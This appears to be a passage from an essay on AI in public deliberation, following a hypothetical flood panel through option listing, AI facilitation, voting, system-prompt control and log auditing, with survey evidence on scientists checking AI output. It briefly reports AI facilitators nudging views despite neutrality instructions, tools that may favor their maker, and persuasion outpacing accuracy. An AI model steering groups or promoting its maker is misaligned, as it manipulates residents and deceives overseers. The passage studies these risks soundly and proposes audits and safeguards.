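*Habermolt* warns that delegates could distort a result while "creating the appearance of broad participation". Residents who later object to the wall might learn that their delegates had voted for it on their behalf. They could blame the company that built the delegates, but the company could reply that users were free to edit the votes, and the council could say that it had relied on the system. Each would have a point, and the residents would still have nobody to hold responsible.

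A simpler approach is to decide beforehand that whoever makes the group's decision is responsible for the result. For the flood plan, the council would be responsible. It would treat delegates' votes as advice, publish how many residents had personally approved their delegate's vote, and give its own reasons for the choice. If the town wanted the votes to bind the council, it would have to ask each resident to confirm their delegate's vote. This takes a minute for one important vote, but doing it for every small one would use up most of the time saved by delegating.

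Responsibility is clearer when panel members use AI as an adviser, because they still cast the votes. Members can explain their votes, face questions about them and lose their seats over them, while a model can produce an explanation but bears none of the consequences. "The AI recommended it" is therefore not enough to justify a vote. Members should be able to defend their choices with facts from the evidence file, in words they would use at a public meeting.

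Secret ballots help during the discussion, when members might otherwise follow the chair or an early majority. The final vote of a public panel should be open, because residents can't question a member whose vote they can't see. The panel can keep both independence and accountability by collecting sealed votes first and then reading them out with names attached.

The record should state, with each member's vote, which model the member consulted about the decision, if any, and whether the member changed position afterward. If the wall was approved eight to three and all eight members in favor had asked the same model, the council would know that their votes reflect far fewer than eight independent opinions. It could then ask those eight for the reasons they had before they consulted the model.

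## Putting the stages together: order, checks and a worked case

A group chooses the best option only if that option survives every stage, so the chances at each stage multiply. Suppose the best option reaches the list 95% of the time, and discussion then finds it 32.6% of the time, the rate for groups without AI in the hiring trial by Córdova and colleagues. The group would choose the best option 0.95 × 0.326, or 31%, of the time. AI facilitation raised the second figure to 56.5%, which would lift the total to 54% if the list stayed as good. The 95% is an assumption, since the researchers gave every group the same three candidates and so didn't measure how often groups list the best option themselves.

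A group that lets AI run the discussion may also let it write the list, and the list could get worse.

| How often the best option is on the list | Group chooses it without AI facilitation | Group chooses it with AI facilitation |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 31% | 54% |
| 80% | 26% | 45% |
| 55% | 18% | 31% |
| 40% | 13% | 23% |

AI-led framing would have to push the first figure, the share of lists that include the best option, below about 55% (0.31 ÷ 0.565) before the group did worse than with no AI. That margin is wide but uncertain, because the trial was small. Groups with AI succeeded 52 times in 92, and groups without it 15 times in 46. The true break-even point could plausibly lie anywhere from 35% to 86%. At 86%, an AI that left the best option off one list in seven, instead of one in twenty, would cancel the facilitator's entire gain.

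The calculation assumes that nobody adds an option later. It also assumes that discussion works as well on the panel's list as it did in the trial, which had three candidates, one right answer and a rule that only a unanimous vote counted. It treats the two stages as independent, meaning the options an AI leaves out would have been no harder to recognize in discussion than the ones it lists.

It matters a good deal whether the stages are independent. Out of 100 panels with AI facilitation, 95 have the best option on the list and about 54 choose it. If AI-led framing removes it from 40 of those lists, and those 40 panels are typical, about 31 panels still choose it. If all 40 would have rejected it anyway, the number stays at 54, and if all 40 would have chosen it, the number falls to 14. An unusual option such as the water meadow is probably easy both to leave out and to vote down, so the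 real loss may be smaller than the 23 panels calculated by assuming independence.

A rule for admitting late options recovers part of the loss. If members restored a quarter of the missing options, a 55% listing rate would become 66%, and the total would rise from 31% to 37%. It also helps if members write their own lists before reading the AI's. In the earlier example of ten members and a water meadow, the meadow reached the list 83% of the time in that order and 63% when members read the same AI's list first. If the meadow is the best option and the facilitator works as well as in the trial, those figures fall to 47% and 36% by the end of the discussion.

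### One panel from first list to final vote

An 11-member flood panel could run all five stages in six meetings. The events below are invented, and no experiment has tested the whole sequence.

Before the first meeting, the chair sends everyone a page on what happened in January. Each member, working alone and without AI, writes a version of the question and a list of options. Nine members list the wall and one lists the water meadow. Staff merge the lists and only then ask an AI what is missing. It adds temporary barriers and flood-proofing for individual houses, and staff label both as the AI's suggestions.

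An AI label affects how people treat a draft. Learning for Sustainability's *AI and the authority of the first synthesis* describes a small team whose strategy discussions had stayed close to the way it already worked. A facilitator then brought in a draft and told the team that AI had produced it. The draft covered more ground than the team had, and the team changed it substantially. This is one practitioner's recollection, but the panel should follow the same order and talk before it sees a draft. The same article advises groups to question a draft before improving it, for example by asking what feels too tidy.

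At the second meeting, before any results arrive, the panel writes down how it will interpret the claims data and how many votes a recommendation needs (seven of 11). Staff then build the evidence file with AI help. They open the source behind each of the 30 statements in the file that could change the decision, and behind 30 others picked at random.

The panel spends the next three meetings on discussion. Members first hand in their votes, which the chair keeps sealed. Córdova and colleagues cite work by Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt showing that groups decide worse when members know each other's preferences. An AI facilitator then summarizes the discussion and prompts quiet members. One member wants an AI to make the case for the wall, so staff set up a second AI, label it as an advocate and limit it to three sourced claims.

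The panel keeps facilitation separate from advocacy because a facilitator chooses which points to repeat and whom to prompt. If it also argued for the wall, members couldn't tell its summaries from its advocacy. The facilitator in the hiring trial did argue at times, but only against whichever candidate was ahead.

The chair numbers every objection. Members raise nine, accept the answers to five and withdraw one, so three go into the final report. At the sixth meeting, everyone votes on paper before anyone speaks, and the chair reads out each vote with the voter's name. The meadow wins eight to three.

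| Safeguard | Rough cost | Sign that it is failing | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private views first | 30 minutes per member | Members ask to see the AI's list before writing | Partial: experiments with individual writers, and hidden-profile experiments on early dissent |
| AI additions second | 1 staff hour | Nobody can say which options came from the AI | Partial: one small experiment compared the two orders |
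| Sources opened | 10 staff hours for 60 claims | Staff approve claims in seconds | Audits found frequent errors, but no trial measured the effect on decisions |
| Rules fixed in advance | 1 hour of a meeting | Someone proposes a new rule after seeing the results | Weak: results from AI agents on one research question |
| Facilitator separate from advocate | 2 staff hours to write and test instructions | Summaries repeat one side's figures | A trial supports facilitation, but the separation is a proposal |
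| Dissent counted | 15 minutes at each of three meetings | Objections vanish without an answer | Experiments support dissent, but counting it is a proposal |
| Private vote last | 10 minutes each for the first and final votes | Members announce their votes beforehand | Proposal: every group in the hiring trial voted privately, so there was no comparison |

At these rates, the safeguards take about 28 hours of members' time, or just over two and a half hours each, and 13 hours of staff time. A panel that doesn't have time for them all should keep the private lists, because nobody can recover what members would have written before they saw the AI's list. Staff can still open a source late in the process, and a chair can still collect objections then.

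### Who writes the AI's instructions

An AI facilitator follows a system prompt, standing instructions that it receives before the discussion starts. Members usually can't see it. The company that sells the meeting software may write part of the prompt and a council officer may write the rest, while the developer that trained the model decides how closely it follows each part. In the immigration study, a single instruction raised Claude Code's favorable verdicts from 2 in 20 to 18 in 20, so whoever writes the system prompt may have more influence than any member of the panel.

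An officer whose mayor has promised a wall shouldn't write the AI facilitator's prompt alone. The panel should approve the prompt as it approves an agenda, attach it to the minutes and allow no changes between meetings without notice. If the supplier keeps its own part of the prompt secret, staff can run the same short practice discussion through the facilitator before each meeting to check whether its behavior has changed. There appears to be no trial comparing panels that control their prompts with panels that don't, so this proposal rests on reasoning rather than a direct test.

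Using one supplier at every stage also means that later stages are unlikely to expose an earlier error. In this case, the panel might use AI to suggest options, summarize evidence, facilitate and draft the report. If each model had a 20% chance of undervaluing the water meadow, and the models' errors were independent, four different models would all undervalue it only 0.16% of the time. If one model did all four jobs, the figure could be as high as 20%. Different companies' models share errors too, so the real figure for four suppliers would be well above 0.16%.

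Using more suppliers also creates more chances for error. With four unrelated models, at least one would undervalue the meadow 59% of the time. Using several suppliers therefore helps only if a later stage can correct an earlier stage's mistakes, which is another reason to accept options proposed late.

The risk extends beyond one town. Forethought's *The good, the bad and the ugly*, an essay on how AI could affect people's ability to work out what is true, says that influencing many AI systems at once could be much easier than influencing many people or organizations. If 500 councils rent the same tool, one edit to its prompt affects all of them. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* adds that a mediocre tool can win trust early and keep it, partly because its maker has a commercial reason to let it produce output that favors it over its rivals.

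A sensible minimum is to have a person, or a model from another developer, check the main model's work. Staff should ask which model each product uses, since two brands may run on the same one. Adding a second product means signing another contract and letting another company hold residents' comments.

### Auditing the process from its logs

An audit months later can use only what the panel saved. The log should hold the system prompts with the date of every change, the name and version of each model, all questions and answers, and the members' original lists and sealed votes. For an AI facilitator, the moments when it did not intervene matter as much as its messages. For example, an auditor who had the hiring trial's scores for each possible intervention could see which ones the software scored but did not make.

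*Learning to GUIDE the Group* (2026) goes further, using a facilitator that follows a rulebook people can read and cites the rules behind each decision. The researchers ran two live studies with 894 adults in total. Although they told the facilitator to stay neutral on contested motions, participants' views moved toward the motions by 0.15 points on a five-point scale in both studies. They warn that such systems could steer groups. Citing the rules makes the facilitator's decisions faster to audit, but the auditor still has to judge whether each rule suited the situation.

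For the flood panel, the auditor could start by tracing the water meadow option from the first list to the vote, noting who proposed it, how many hours staff spent on it, and how much space each summary gave it. If staff spent two hours on the meadow and 60 on the wall, the panel compared a rough idea with a fully developed plan.

The auditor next checks whether the facilitator treated the options evenly. Suppose it challenged the meadow six times and the wall twice. A facilitator equally likely to challenge either would produce a split at least that uneven 29% of the time, so eight messages are weak evidence of bias. The auditor can get more evidence by rerunning the facilitator on the same conversation many times, with the options renamed A and B in half the runs. If it challenges the meadow much more often when the option has its real name, the model itself is probably biased against the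 meadow. The auditor has to do these reruns before the supplier retires that version of the model.

Finally, the auditor can compare first and final votes with the record of who consulted which AI. The auditor should be someone who did not choose the tools or take a side. The panel should decide at the start who may read the logs, because members may speak less freely if they expect their remarks to appear in the local paper.

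### More ideas than anyone can test

Most of these safeguards involve checking, which takes longer when AI supplies more to check. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and United Kingdom. About 44% said that over two years their main bottleneck had moved toward later stages such as experiments and data collection. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk.

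The same survey produced the often-repeated figure that AI saves scientists nearly seven hours a week. According to Campus Technology's *AI's Productivity Gains in Science Tempered by Time Spent Validating Outputs* (2026), that average covers only those who reported a net saving. Codreanu told Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, that 46% of the people who save time spend more than a quarter of it checking AI output. For someone who saves seven hours, that is more than an hour and three quarters.

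These are people's own estimates, and without a comparison group they can't show how much of the shift AI caused. Hall notes that the survey recruited scientists through online panels, which may have attracted frequent AI users. Codreanu acknowledged to Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, that the survey didn't measure the quality of the hypotheses waiting to be tested. About half the scientists said that AI encouraged safer projects in their own work, although most also reported broader research agendas. Scarce testing time could be one reason for the safer projects, since they are easier to justify when only a few projects can go ahead.

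Google DeepMind gives an example of how AI can help at an early stage. The microbiologist José Penadés and his team spent most of a decade working out how some superbugs spread antibiotic resistance. In 2024 he described the unpublished problem to the company's Co-Scientist system, and within two days it returned five possible explanations and ranked his team's first. Having that list at the start might have saved years of searching, but researchers would still have needed laboratory work to show which of the five was right.

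Another study suggests that scientists check AI output selectively. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analyzed over half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. When exploring research directions, they often asked the AI what to investigate. They followed up on its output after about a third of requests, and more often when the work needed greater expertise. All three researchers have ties to OpenAI, and the messages don't include any checking done outside the chat.

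The flood panel's main constraint is probably the hydrologist's time. If she can assess four options by June and AI lengthens the list from five to 15, the share she can assess falls from 80% to 27%, leaving 11 options unassessed instead of one. The extra AI ideas may also be weaker on average. In *IdeaTaste* (2026), experts compared AI research proposals that matched no later human work with human papers that were also unmatched, and judged the AI proposals less feasible and less likely to succeed. That comparison may favor the human ideas, because published papers describe finished work.

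The panel can keep its long list, since a short one would bring back the framing problem. It can ask the hydrologist at the start how many full assessments she can do, then give every option an hour of rough screening to choose which ones get them. At least one full assessment should go to an option that looks odd, because rough screening tends to favor familiar ones.

### Do good and bad tools reinforce themselves?

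AI might also make checking easier. Forethought argues that whether people adopt the tools that do it well could depend on early choices. People with good information and reasoning tools can more easily recognize what else would improve their reasoning, so they pick better tools next time, while people with bad ones find it harder to notice the problem. Forethought's historical examples are the Scientific Revolution, in which better methods helped people develop still better ones, and cults that make members cut off friends who might question the group.

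AI also creates feedback loops. Models learn partly from text that earlier models wrote, so inaccurate output can make later models less accurate. Early products also shape what people expect from AI, which affects what companies can sell.

In the past, such spirals have been limited because keeping up a distortion takes many willing helpers, and because people who have been fooled grow suspicious and build new ways to check. Forethought worries that AI could replace the helpers and change the information people see faster than they can adapt. It also suggests that the bad spiral may be the stronger one, though it says it hasn't explored this much.

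The argument is plausible at the scale of a council. A town that logs its AI's errors will learn which tool to drop; without a log, it may renew the contract because the summaries read well. As a forecast for society, the argument rests on analogies, and nobody has measured how strong the loops are. Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), an earlier version of the argument, called the case for lasting effects less solid than the case that AI's influence on reasoning matters at all. It recommended independent evaluators to test, for instance, whether an AI contradicts itself when talking to different audiences. It also recommended several verifying institutions with different political ties, so that most people could trust at least one.

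### Fast feedback and slow questions

A serious objection is that better AI won't improve all reasoning evenly. Developers can train a model intensively on tasks where a computer or a quick experiment can check the answer, such as writing code or proving theorems. Answers to questions of strategy and philosophy can't be checked this way. AI could therefore keep getting better at building things while remaining mediocre at judging what to build. On Forethought's podcast in June 2026, the computer engineer Wei Dai, who has long written about AI safety, discussed whether the wisdom of leading AI systems must lag dangerously behind their ability in coding, mathematics and science.

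Forethought accepts much of this. Its 2024 essay says that technology usually gets better feedback than forecasting, policy or philosophy, and that it is easier to measure whether an AI has persuaded someone than whether it has persuaded them of something true. The second point connects the objection to the persuasion experiments, because if feedback comes sooner on persuasion than on truth, ordinary commercial training could improve an AI's persuasiveness faster than its accuracy.

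The evidence fits the objection fairly well. AI has solved open problems in mathematics, yet leading models scored near chance when they compared research proposals. Forecasting is a partial exception. The best bots now roughly match experienced forecasters on messy political and economic questions, probably because those questions resolve within months and the forecasts can then be scored. This suggests that AI's performance depends more on how soon the answer is known than on whether the subject is technical.

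In *Can AI do philosophy?*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog is more hopeful, and gives about a 60% chance that people could in principle build AI that finds the right answers to important moral questions. The blogger argues that general intelligence let people make progress in philosophy even though evolution never selected them for it. People can also recognize better philosophy than they can write, so philosophers could grade AI systems until some surpassed them, and those systems could grade the next generation. Another plan, from the researcher Carl Shulman, is to train several systems to reason in different ways, see which does best on questions with known answers, and trust that one on the rest.

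The essay admits a weak point in both plans. Careful reasoning may only make a system's views consistent with its starting assumptions, and methods that work on checkable questions may fail on others. The grading plan also needs judges who can tell a good argument from a merely convincing one. In the contest with human debaters, people felt they had learned as much from false claims as from true ones, which is a bad sign for that plan. Trained philosophers may do better.

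The flood panel can use the distinction without settling the dispute. It can rely on AI more for estimating the chance of high water this spring than for deciding whether farms or riverside homes deserve more protection. It can also look for early signs on questions that take decades to answer. Nobody will know for fifty years how much risky building a flood wall encouraged, but the town can count planning applications for land behind the wall after two years, and each panel member can predict that number now.
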